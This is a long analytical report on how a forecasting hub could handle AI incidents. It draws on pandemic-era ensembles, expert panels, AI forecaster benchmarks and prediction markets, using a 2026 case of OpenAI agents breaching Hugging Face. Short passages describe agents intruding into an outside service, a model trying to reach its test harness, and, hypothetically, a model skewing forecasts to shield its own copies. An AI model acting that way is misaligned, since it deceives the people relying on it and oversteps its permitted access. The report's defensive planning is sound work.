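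The choice of practice cases would matter as much as their number. A hub that practised only on past disasters would reward forecasters who always predict disaster, so it would also need incidents that looked alarming at first and then died down. Practising only on quiet periods would be just as misleading. Reich and colleagues warn that three- and four-week forecasts could look accurate for months before a long run of failures. They wanted to see good forecasts through both the rise and the fall of another wave before restoring those horizons. For an AI hub, the equivalent would be several practice cases that grew quickly and then stopped, with forecasts recorded throughout.

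## How forecasts are combined and what combining gains

A hub can combine its teams' forecasts even when it cannot tell which team is best. The pandemic hubs mostly gave every team equal weight, and their combined forecasts, or ensembles, were usually among the better forecasts available, though not always the best. The method of combining mattered most when one team disagreed sharply with the rest.

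### Mean, median and pool

Suppose teams A, B and C forecast next week's hospital admissions in a city. At the 0.9 quantile level, A forecasts 150, B 180 and C 900, so each team gives a 10% chance that admissions will exceed its number. The median of the three values is 180 and the mean is 410. The hub repeats whichever calculation it uses at every other quantile level to produce the combined forecast.

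A hub can also pool simulated trajectories, each of which is one run of a model, such as one possible path of daily admissions over the next four weeks. If three teams submit 1,000 trajectories each, the 0.9 quantile of the pool is the value that the highest 300 of the 3,000 exceed. If A and B have no trajectories above 400, those 300 all come from C, and the pool's 0.9 quantile is C's own 0.7 quantile, which might be 600.

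Pooling gives a wider forecast than averaging quantiles because it counts disagreement between teams as a further source of uncertainty:

variance of the pool = average of the teams' variances + variance of their means

*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining a pair of bell-shaped forecasts, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 and the other centred on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging their quantiles gives a single bell curve centred on 110, with a standard deviation of 7.5. The pool, which averages their probabilities, also has a mean of 110, but it has two humps and a standard deviation of about 12.7. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, explains that the two methods always give the same mean.

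Whether it is better to average the teams' quantiles or pool their distributions depends on why the teams disagree. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) simulated an outbreak in which some models assumed that immunity lasts and others that it fades. There would be 500 to 1,000 infections over a year if it lasted, and there could be 1,500 to 2,000 if it faded. Averaging the quantiles concentrated the forecast between 1,000 and 1,500, a range neither assumption made likely. Pooling kept both possibilities and scored better against 84% of the simulated outcomes. When the models disagreed only about how fast the disease spread, and the truth was the average of their assumptions, averaging the quantiles gave the better forecast of the peak's size 71% of the time.

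Pooling can also help when a data point is doubtful. In the first week of the 2023–24 influenza season, the team that built *Flusion* (2024), a US forecasting model, pooled forecasts made with and without the latest data point.

Shandross and colleagues compared the methods on two seasons of real US influenza forecasts. A relative WIS below 1 is better than the baseline.

| Method | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside 50% intervals | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
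|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 0.73 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 0.80 | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of quantiles | 0.84 | 46% | 78% |

The pool did best partly because the second season had unusual timing and a large peak, and most individual models were overconfident. In calmer periods, pooled forecasts tend to be too wide. Three individual models scored better than all three ensembles, one of them only barely, but nobody could have been sure beforehand which ones would.

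Trajectories also show how one day relates to the next. Moss and colleagues could therefore estimate the probability that Victoria's 14-day average would fall below the government's threshold by counting the share of trajectories in which it did. Separate quantiles for each day could not have given them that probability.

### When one team stands apart

Whether the median (180) or the mean (410) is better depends on why team C forecast 900. If C had a software error and 170 patients arrive, the median is almost exactly right. If C had noticed a new variant and 800 patients arrive, both are far too low, but the mean is closer.

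The WIS can guide the choice between the mean and the median. For a 0.9 quantile, it penalises being one patient too low nine times as heavily as being one patient too high. In the example, using the mean instead of the median adds 230 penalty points if C is wrong and removes 2,070 if C is right. The mean therefore has the better expected score if C has more than a one-in-ten chance of being right. For the central forecast, where errors in both directions count equally, C would need a better-than-even chance. A hub could reasonably ignore C in its central estimate and still let C raise the upper limit.

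Extreme forecasts were common. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US hub chose its methods for combining forecasts. The hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020. In February 2021, Ohio's data showed a large spike in deaths, and the next week's data spread those deaths over earlier dates. Some teams' forecasts for the state differed by orders of magnitude, and an ensemble based on the mean would have failed badly that week. At most other times, the mean and median ensembles scored about the same.

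But a team that disagreed with the rest was sometimes right. At the start of new waves of cases, typically no more than two forecasters accurately predicted the exponential growth, so a median of all the teams was bound to discard their forecasts. The hub could not simply have screened out bad forecasts by eye, because forecasts of growth that never came looked much like the few that correctly predicted the Omicron wave.

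A median of a few very different forecasts can also have an odd shape. In November 2020, Bracher and colleagues published an ensemble forecast of Polish cases whose 0.25 and 0.5 quantiles were almost identical, which implied a 25% chance that the count would fall in the very narrow range between them. The mean had a more realistic shape.

### Weights based on past scores

Giving more weight to forecasters who have done well seems an obvious improvement. The method that Ray and colleagues tested gave each model a weight based on its relative WIS, s, over the previous 12 weeks:

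weight = e^(−θ × s) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all models

If θ is zero, every model has the same weight. A larger θ gives more weight to the best models. With θ at 2, three models with relative scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 would receive weights of 54%, 30% and 16%. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have given the best ensemble scores over the recent past. They then took a weighted mean or a weighted median of the ten best recent models. In a weighted median, a model with more than half of the weight almost entirely determines the result.

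Weighting improved forecasts of both cases and deaths during the development period, which ended in April 2021. Ray and colleagues then stopped changing their methods and tested them on new forecasts until March 2022. Weighting still improved death forecasts but made case forecasts worse.

For deaths, a few models were consistently good, and the weighted ensemble beat the plain median in nearly every week. For cases, weighting worked well while the LNQ team was taking part. After LNQ left in June 2021, much of the weight moved to the Karlen-pypm model. In July it was the only model in the hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. As the wave faded, the model's weight rose but it predicted continued growth, and within weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened with another model during Omicron.

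The hub adopted weights for deaths in November 2021, and in January 2022 it capped any one model's weight at 30%. In tests on past data, a cap near that level greatly improved the weighted case forecasts, mainly near the peaks. In Europe, weighting did worse than the plain median for cases and deaths. One likely reason is that about half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best overall left some countries with very few models.

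Weights might work better if they depended on the phase of the outbreak. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* describes an ensemble that ranked models by how well they did at different rates of transmission, and it beat the traditional methods. But the outbreaks were simulated, and a hub would need a record of how each model performed in each phase before it could use this method.

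### How many teams are enough

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, tested this on the European hub's forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France between March 2021 and March 2022. They formed ensembles from every combination of models that had submitted often enough, and compared each with the median of all available models.

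Most of the gain came from increasing the ensemble from two models to four. Nearly all ensembles of at least four models beat the baseline, and adding more improved the average score only slowly. Larger ensembles also differed less from one another, so it mattered less which models a hub had.

Becker and colleagues also tried combining only the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. This did not consistently help, whether or not the best of them were given extra weight. Some small ensembles beat the full one, but there was no reliable way to identify them in advance.

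Past scores may help a hub that can support only four teams, but may offer little to one that already has fifteen. *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an older American study, found that choosing the models with the best individual records beat a random ensemble of the same size 63% of the time, and choosing the combination that had worked best together did so 88% of the time. These results seem to conflict with those of Becker and colleagues, but Becker and colleagues compared their selections with an ensemble of every model, which is harder to beat than a random few. Even in the American data, the best past combination of four only roughly matched the hub's published ensemble.

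Fox and colleagues recommend combining at least four models. Going from four to seven improved forecasts of influenza admissions by only 2% on average, but it cut the spread in performance between ensembles by more than half. Becker and colleagues similarly advise collecting about four to six models and taking their unweighted median.

Diversity had no clear effect in the European data, where ensembles that mixed simulations of disease transmission with purely statistical models did about as well as ensembles of a single type. This is surprising because accurate models that disagree should, in theory, cancel out more of one another's errors. But the sample contained few single-type ensembles and no near-identical models, so it cannot show what happens when several teams submit almost the same forecast.

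### Australia's small ensemble

The Australian consortium worked with two to four models, three on average. Each team supplied 2,000 trajectories for each state and territory. The consortium pooled these and weighted each team equally, regardless of how many versions of its model the team submitted.

Moss and colleagues evaluated about 100,000 daily predictions made between July 2020 and December 2022. On days with at least one case, the ensemble ranked first or second about two-thirds of the time and in the top three 98.7% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on the score they used, an ensemble can never do worse than the average of its members. With three models, it therefore could not rank last of four and was guaranteed a place in the top three.

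The margins between the models and the ensemble are better evidence. Three of the four models typically scored 7%, 14% and 19% worse than the ensemble, and the fourth, from Monash University, did about as well as the ensemble. No model was reliably best around the peaks. Before Victoria's peak in August 2020, the University of Melbourne's model predicted continued exponential growth and scored 37% worse than the ensemble. After the peak, it confidently predicted a decline and scored 31% better than the ensemble.

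Pooling had a cost too. In March 2022 one very uncertain model made the combined intervals for Victoria extremely wide.

The ensemble failed in the first Omicron wave, from January to March 2022. Its forecasts were overconfident, first too low and then too high, and they put the peaks about two weeks late. All four teams were contributing, although some missed weeks, so having more models did not prevent the failure. The models that simulated transmission did not account for how much less the vaccines protected against Omicron, and testing habits were changing quickly. Two teams tried different assumptions about immunity and testing, but after they refitted their models to the same case counts, the forecasts changed little.

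### Errors that teams share

Combining forecasts cancels errors only if the teams make different ones. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its official count. Bracher and colleagues report that only two teams, both based in Poland, allowed for this. A median of the forecasts would have repeated the majority's error, because those teams all relied on the same misleading count.

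A simple formula shows how much shared error costs. If n forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have a correlation r (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), then their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters.

| Forecasters | Worth, if r = 0.2 | Worth, if r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Both correlations in the table are realistic. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three language models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By this formula, a hundred models with errors as correlated as these would be equivalent to fewer than two independent forecasters, while six people could be equivalent to three.

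Models have improved since GPT-4o, but better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the strongest off-the-shelf models also made very similar forecasts. The best way to allocate five forecasts per question was to spread them over four models, one of them specially trained.

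Querying the models separately does not help either. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that language models asked separately for trading signals still agreed with one another.

A majority vote can also discard the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when 15 language models voted on questions about Colombian law, the majority was right 84% of the time and the best single model 91%. At least one model had the right answer to 98% of the questions. A median of forecasts can lose information in the same way, though this study tested legal questions rather than forecasts.

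### Combining forecasts in an AI incident

If the pandemic results carry over, a hub for AI incidents would need only a few teams, perhaps four to six, which is encouraging for a system that has to publish within an hour or two. But the European teams built their models separately. An ensemble of six teams that all put the same question to the same language model would behave much like a single forecaster.

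Teams that work independently can still make the same error if they use the same data. Before OpenAI's revision of 28 July, every team working from the companies' public statements would have started from a count of one affected service, and their agreement would have made the combined forecast look more certain than it was.

A hub could ask each team to name its main data source and any language model it used, and combine similar forecasts with each other first. Suppose four teams that rely on the same language model give a 20%, 20%, 25% and 25% chance that a second victim will come forward, and a team of human investigators gives 60%. The median of the five is 25%. If the hub averages the four to 22.5% and then gives the two groups equal weight, the combined forecast is about 41%. Ray and colleagues suggest a similar approach for epidemic models. The approach is risky because the human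 team now has half the weight and could be wrong.

The choice between median and pool may matter more for AI than it did for COVID-19. In the hours after an intrusion, teams might disagree about whether the attack is still going on. If three of five teams think it is over and expect about five affected organisations, while two think it is spreading and expect about 200, the median at every quantile level comes from the three low forecasts. The median forecast would show almost no chance of a large incident, while a pool would put that chance at about 40% because two of the five teams expect one.

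Equal weights are the natural starting point for a first incident. Scores from practice rounds could later justify modest differences in weight, with a cap like the American one.

The hub would also need a quick way to check an outlying forecast, as the Australian teams could in their weekly reviews. In an AI incident, a coordinator could phone the outlying team before publishing and, if its explanation was sound, publish its forecast alongside the combined one. The hardest case would be a team that could not explain its forecast. On 20 July some OpenAI staff knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, and five outside teams would have outvoted them in a median. But if the staff had submitted a forecast without reasons, the hub could not have told it apart from a mistake.

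## Forecasting before there are data for a model

In the first hours of an incident, a hub may have no counts to fit a model to, but it can ask people and AI systems for probabilities. The people might be domain experts, generalists with a good forecasting record, or traders in a prediction market. Researchers have scored all these kinds of forecasters, though rarely on questions that had to be answered within hours.

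### How a panel turns judgement into a forecast

Structured expert elicitation is a procedure for combining several people's judgement. It usually runs as follows:

1. The organisers write a question with an exact resolution rule and ask for a number. Experts often prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock told a panel that Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reported on.
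2. Each member answers privately, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person.
3. The members compare answers and explain their reasons.
4. Each member revises privately.
5. The organisers pool the revised answers.

Suppose five people estimate the chance that a second organisation will confirm a break-in within 24 hours. They first answer 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 70%. When they discuss their answers, the fifth person explains that the stolen passwords also open accounts elsewhere, which the others had missed. The five then revise their answers to 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 65%, and the average rises from 29% to 39%.

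The pooling rule matters less after a discussion like this. Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, trims extreme answers and takes the geometric mean of the remaining odds, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If the panel dropped its highest and lowest answers and pooled the rest this way, it would get 35% after the discussion but only 21% before it, because trimming would have removed the answer from the one person who knew about the passwords.

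### What US experts forecast in early 2020

In February 2020, before any large computer model of the US epidemic was public, researchers began surveying specialists in infectious disease modelling every week. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) evaluates the 13 surveys, which ran until May. Between 15 and 22 experts answered each one. The organisers averaged the experts' probability distributions with equal weights and sent the results to state and federal health agencies. From 9 March, the experts received weekly feedback on their earlier forecasts, but they did not discuss and revise their answers.

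In mid-March, when the US had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, the combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The eventual count was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000. The experts' central estimates, which ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000 across five surveys, were also too low. Their intervals were very wide, with one starting at 6,000 deaths and another ending at 1.7 million. Even so, an official who read the March forecast would have known that more than 100,000 deaths were more likely than not.

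In the first four surveys, the central estimates of the coming week's cases were 51% too low on average. In the next nine, the average error was only 2.5%, although overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in that figure. The feedback may have improved the forecasts, but case growth also slowed in April and the organisers changed the format of the question.

All 13 of the 90% intervals for weekly cases contained the outcome, which suggests that they were somewhat too wide. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* looks at the survey of 16–17 March, whose published 80% intervals were both too low. They were 7,061 to 24,180 cases by 22 March, when the true figure was 33,404, and 10,500 to 81,500 by 29 March, when it was 139,061. The experts had thought growth that fast was possible but unlikely.

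The experts did worst at estimating how many infections had gone undetected. Their median estimates of the share found by testing ranged from 6% to 16%. Some later models estimated that the share was as low as 0.1%, though these estimates are very uncertain too. Computer models published at the time gave figures similar to the experts', so a hub that compared the two would have found reassuring agreement. In an AI incident, a panel that knew of one affected company might similarly underestimate the number of undiscovered break-ins.

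The combined forecast was more dependable than the individual experts' forecasts. In the first five surveys, the typical expert's case forecast scored worse than a forecast that spread probability evenly across the range of the experts' answers. The combined forecast ranked in the top half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions. Giving more weight to experts with better past scores did not significantly improve it.

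Each survey opened on Monday and closed on Tuesday. An AI incident that doubled every 12 hours could grow up to sixteenfold in two days, so a panel would have to meet by phone and answer two or three questions instead of six. Its members would need practice with the format beforehand.

### Human and model forecasts in Germany and Poland

By autumn 2020 there were enough models to compare directly with human judgement. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, asked volunteers to draw their own forecasts in a web application. They submitted the average of these forecasts to the German and Polish hub every week for 21 weeks. They also submitted forecasts from two models of their own. A "renewal" model extended the latest growth rate, and a "convolution" model predicted deaths from earlier cases.

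The table gives each method's weighted interval score two weeks ahead, divided by that of the hub's other models combined. Lower is better.

| Method | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's other models combined | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

People were better than models at forecasting cases, but models were better at forecasting deaths. A model can calculate the delay between cases and deaths, which a person has to guess. Cases depend more on factors that are hard to model. When German cases stopped rising in November, no method predicted it, but the volunteers adjusted their forecasts fastest. They may have known about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules that followed.

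The volunteers, however, were far too confident. Their 90% intervals for cases contained only 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. Bosse and colleagues suggest widening such intervals afterwards, or showing people a model's forecast to help them judge the uncertainty.

The crowd was also small, and a typical forecast combined predictions from only six people. Of the 32 participants, 17 called themselves experts. Most people dropped out after one submission, and the only two who took part every week had co-written the study. It is encouraging for a hub with little time that so few people could beat a set of models, but they had months of data to work from. Bosse and colleagues describe an earlier comparison that is closer to the first days of an incident. People did slightly worse than models at predicting the 2014–15 chikungunya outbreak in the Americas, where the disease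 was largely new, although they had beaten models at predicting US influenza.

### Experts or practised generalists

Tetlock's tournaments identified a small group of unusually accurate generalists, whom he called superforecasters. They express their forecasts as numerical probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Their advantage over specialists is less certain than their reputation suggests. IFP, a US think tank, became less confident in it after reviewing the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

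It would make sense to have both specialists and generalists forecast an AI incident. A security engineer would know which systems a stolen credential gives access to, while a generalist might ask how often a company's first count of victims has proved accurate.

A good record from quiet times is weak evidence of skill in a crisis. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who always says 0% has a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. Even over fifty years that included one catastrophe, their total squared-error penalties would be nearly the same, at 1.00 and 0.98. The essay also warns that forecasters may not have thought of the right explanation, and that carefully updating among wrong ones does not help. For example, neither of Hugging Face's two early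 guesses about its intruder was right.

### How good AI forecasters are

AI forecasters are usually general-purpose language models inside a program that makes them search for news, break the question into parts and combine several attempts. They have improved very quickly. Metaculus has compared teams of AI forecasters, or bots, with its professional forecasters since 2024. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, its score is

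100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots say 60% and the professionals say 70%, the bots score −15.4. A score of zero means a tie.

| Tournament | Top bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

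Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The time limits make the result more relevant to emergencies. In the spring tournament, professionals had three days for each question, while bots had 90 minutes and received new questions every two hours, day and night. The tournament did not test professionals with a 90-minute limit, but they would presumably do worse.

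AI and human forecasters differ even more in speed and price outside tournaments. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described an AI forecast that took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources, and said that human superforecasters may need weeks. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He is a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. He also writes that the systems are sometimes overconfident, cannot read some web pages and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

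Results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, suggest the same. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to account for the gap, which it says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Metaculus's comparison avoids the problem because its professionals answer the same questions at the same time as the bots.

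### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. Traders with new information have a reason to trade on it quickly, so the price can change without anyone organising a panel.

Some ForecastBench questions come from existing markets, and entrants receive the current market price. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had covered 527 forecasters, and Dominus (2026) calculated that none had reliably beaten that price. At least 442 had done worse. A system can therefore score well on these questions mostly by staying close to the market price. No such price would exist in the first hours of an incident.

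Before a prediction market could produce a forecast, someone would have to write a contract and enough people would have to trade it. Astral Codex Ten points out that traders exploit resolution rules that don't match the question's intended meaning, a danger that grows when the rules are written in a hurry. Employees who bet on what they knew would make the price more accurate, but they would also profit from confidential information. An attacker could bet on the success of the attack. A market would therefore be more useful as one input to a hub, probably from the second or third day, than as its main source.

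### When little has been published

AI forecasters depend heavily on the information they can find. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a small forecasting model that received news articles with each question. The model was right 86–94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and about 30% of the time when they did not. A larger model would probably do better from general knowledge, but between 16 and 20 July 2026 there was no public report for it to find that named OpenAI as the operator of the agents.

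*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) found that additional news coverage can make language models' forecasts less accurate. Early reports of an incident often repeat a single statement, so ten articles may provide no more information than one.

Raw data may not fill the gap either. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) asked language models to predict whether violence would escalate in conflict zones, and scored them on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching real escalations and penalises false alarms. In zones that get little news coverage, Llama 3.3 scored 0.34 and GPT-4o 0.17, even when given recent conflict data. Always predicting escalation scored 0.40, as did a simple statistical model using the same data. Both language models are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones may read such data better. Still, a hub should test its AI forecasters on obscure events as well as famous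 ones, because good scores on elections and share prices are weak evidence of how well they will forecast in the first six hours of an intrusion.

### Groups that are already standing by

Sentinel is a small organisation designed for this kind of work. It has a foresight team, which draws on forecasters from Samotsvety, and an emergency response team. Language models sort through millions of news items a week, and the forecasters then put probabilities on the most worrying developments and publish a newsletter. If they judge the risk high enough, they alert the response team, then the public, and keep forecasting during the response. Sentinel's *Emergency response team* described a nine-member team and a search for reservists who could drop other work at short notice.

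The organisation is cheap to run. Its proposal *Sentinel* discusses raising the forecasting budget from about $85,000 a year to $264,000, and paying outside specialists, including some in AI safety, about $2,000 a month. It also notes that forecasters are generally better value part-time. Part-time staffing is sensible for a weekly newsletter, but it leaves open who would respond to an incident overnight.

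RAND, which ran the crisis exercises, also runs a forecasting platform called the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and ForecastBench uses some of its questions. Such a platform has a pool of people who already know how to state and update a probability. Neither Sentinel nor RAND seems to have published a guaranteed response time or a scored record from emergencies. The Metaculus bots have a record at 90 minutes, but on ordinary questions.

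A hub could measure response time with little effort by sending a practice question at a random hour, recording how long it took to get five usable answers, and scoring them later. After a few months it would know whether it could promise a forecast within two hours, and how much accuracy it lost by not waiting until morning.

### Foreseeing a capability and forecasting an incident

The day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the exact details would have been hard to predict but the capability was no surprise. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found that two leading models could consistently take over a simulated company network, which it estimated would take human experts several days. It had also described a model that was given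 an impossible task and tried to reach the system running the test.

This judgement was made afterwards, when the relevant warnings were easy to pick out. Forecasts recorded in advance were more mixed. Epoch AI also analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would score on five tests by the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exact for mathematics and machine-learning research, but too low for cybersecurity, the test that mattered most for July 2026. The best cybersecurity score was 35% when they answered. They expected it to reach 62%, and it reached 82%. Some had assumed that developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

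Forecasters of AI capabilities can use test scores that accumulate over months, and an error of 20 points still leaves time to prepare. During an incident, forecasters have to estimate who else is affected and whether the attack has stopped, perhaps from one company's statement. Knowledge of capabilities helps at the start. On 16 July, a forecaster who knew the British results had good reason to include an AI developer's own testing among the possible sources of the attack, but could not tell from those results whether the agents had entered one outside service or five.

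A hub therefore needs to score the two tasks separately. Someone who predicted in January that AI agents would break into a company this year deserves credit, but that prediction doesn't show that they can forecast what the agents will do over the next few days.

### If the AI forecasters are part of the problem

An AI incident might disable or discredit the tools a hub relies on. Until 21 July, a hub that wanted to stop using the model behind the Hugging Face attack would not have known which one to drop, because Hugging Face had described it as unknown (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Once OpenAI named its own models, many forecasting systems could have been affected. Among the independent bot makers in Metaculus's spring tournament who answered a survey, the ten best-placed all used OpenAI's models somewhere in their systems.

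A model might deliberately give misleading forecasts to protect other copies of itself. To do so, it would have to recognise the incident, have a reason to interfere and avoid disagreeing too obviously with other forecasters. This risk deserves attention when the suspected model is also the forecaster, but ordinary failures seem more likely. Attackers could plant false reports for AI forecasters to find, which would mislead even an honest model. A developer might also withdraw a model while investigating it, or a cyberattack might cut off access to it.

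AI models' safeguards could also hinder forecasters. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. A model might also refuse to discuss an attack in the detail a forecaster needs. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that unequal access to models is already hurting people who defend software. A hub could arrange access for its forecasters before an incident, much as the companies already do for some security researchers.

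The best protection is probably to avoid depending on any one supplier. A hub could use models from two or three developers and keep an openly available model on its own computers, where no outside company can switch it off. A slightly worse forecast from this backup would be better than none. The backup would be some months behind the best models, which matters because Metaculus's top bots went from 20 points behind the professionals to about one point behind in less than a year.

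The human panel should submit its answers before seeing those of the AI systems, so that the two sets are independent. If they differ sharply, the hub has a reason to look for planted information, a missed fact or a compromised model. In the July 2026 case, a small panel able to phone Hugging Face could also have asked whom the company suspected, which the AI systems could not do.

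## How policymakers used pandemic forecasts, and where communication failed

Researchers know much less about how officials used pandemic forecasts than about how accurate the forecasts were. Most accounts come from the modellers, who had an interest in showing that their work mattered. Still, some of these accounts describe specific decisions. Two well-documented failures also show how a projection can mislead people.

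### Decisions that forecasts informed

Throughout September and October 2020, Moss and colleagues told the Victorian government how likely the state was to meet each of its thresholds for easing the lockdown on each day of the next four weeks. These probabilities suited the decision well because a minister planning to reopen wants to know how likely the state is to qualify by a given date, which a chart of expected daily cases does not directly show.

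A forecast could be useful even when its dates were wrong. In January 2022, Omicron kept so many Australians off work that food supplies were disrupted and people began panic buying. Governments wanted to know when the wave would peak, but the forecasts put the peaks about two weeks too late. Moss and colleagues say that officials still found it useful to hear that cases would start to fall within weeks. An employer could have used that to decide whether to arrange cover for one month or six, but not to choose which week to cancel leave. Later that year, the forecasts correctly indicated that the next peaks would be no larger than July's.

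*Data generation and modeling during COVID-19* (Nixon, Truelove and Gardner, 2026) reports that the Scenario Modeling Hub directly informed the US federal vaccine committee's recommendations on multiple occasions, so the advice on vaccinating young children was not an isolated case. In Belgium, projections of hospital admissions under different scenarios influenced when the government imposed restrictions, according to *The importance of investing in data, models, experiments, team science* (Grieve, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

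Other uses were more local. In interviews for *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (Christen, Ombajo and colleagues, 2026), an official in Madagascar described using daily forecasts to move ambulances, and one in Malawi described using forecasts to choose sites for treatment centres. In Iceland, projections from a university team helped officials justify a rapid expansion of intensive care.

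Sometimes a simple rule was enough. Hawaii needed to know how many hotel rooms to reserve for infected people who could not isolate at home. Lee, Do and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling*, describe how officials multiplied the number of cases from the previous 14 days by 10%, roughly the share of residents who lived in a shared bedroom. With 1,400 recent cases, the state would have needed about 140 places.

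None of these accounts can show what officials would have done without the forecasts. The Australian team produced 152 weekly reports but lacked the capacity to formally assess how officials interpreted them. It also counted an inaccurate forecast as a success if the likely effect of a new policy explained the error. That is reasonable, since people often forecast a bad outcome in order to prevent it, but it makes failures harder to identify.

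### What modellers and officials said in surveys

In autumn 2023, Nixon and colleagues surveyed 112 people who had worked on the US pandemic response, recruiting them through email lists. Most of the 30 who mainly used data and models found them helpful. Of the users asked about working with researchers, 70% said it had improved their understanding of the situation, and more than half said it had directly affected their decisions. A quarter of users thought politics mostly determined decisions.

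Both modellers and users named data quality and availability as their biggest problem. They most wanted reliable counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. More than a third of users lacked data for the places they were responsible for.

Only a third of the modellers who had worked with officials or other users heard whether or how their work had been useful. Without that feedback, a team could keep improving its score on a target that nobody needed.

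The favourable results should be treated with some caution. The email lists probably reached people who already had links with academic modellers, and half of the 30 users had helped to build models. The survey also did not target elected politicians, and respondents had to recall events from as far back as early 2020.

British advisers described a similar gap. For *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface* (2021), McCabe and Donnelly contacted 174 people, most of whom had attended government advisory groups, and received 46 replies. Many respondents said that information flowed mainly from modellers to decision-makers, often through an intermediary. According to openDemocracy, Graham Medley, who chaired the government's modelling group, later told the UK's public inquiry that ministers had not shared their policies or explained what they would count as success.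 Without that information, modellers have to guess which options to compare.

Between September 2024 and March 2025, Christen and colleagues surveyed 143 people in 46 countries, recruited through professional networks, social media and a conference. They also analysed 11 interviews. They asked survey respondents what gave them confidence in a forecast, and the table shows how many chose an explicit statement of uncertainty, such as a prediction interval.

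| Income level of country | Respondents who chose it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18 of 25 | 72% |
| Upper-middle | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| Lower-middle | 12 of 35 | 34% |
| Low | 3 of 13 | 23% |

The difference between richer and poorer countries is too large to be explained by chance, but the individual figures are rough. Even if the 13 people from low-income countries had been a random sample, the true share there could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 50%. Officials from Zimbabwe and Laos, among others, described using comparisons between scenarios, which are another way to show uncertainty, so the result does not mean that officials in poorer countries wanted forecasters to hide their doubts. In all four groups, many people said they trusted forecasts more when they knew the modellers' earlier work or could talk to them.

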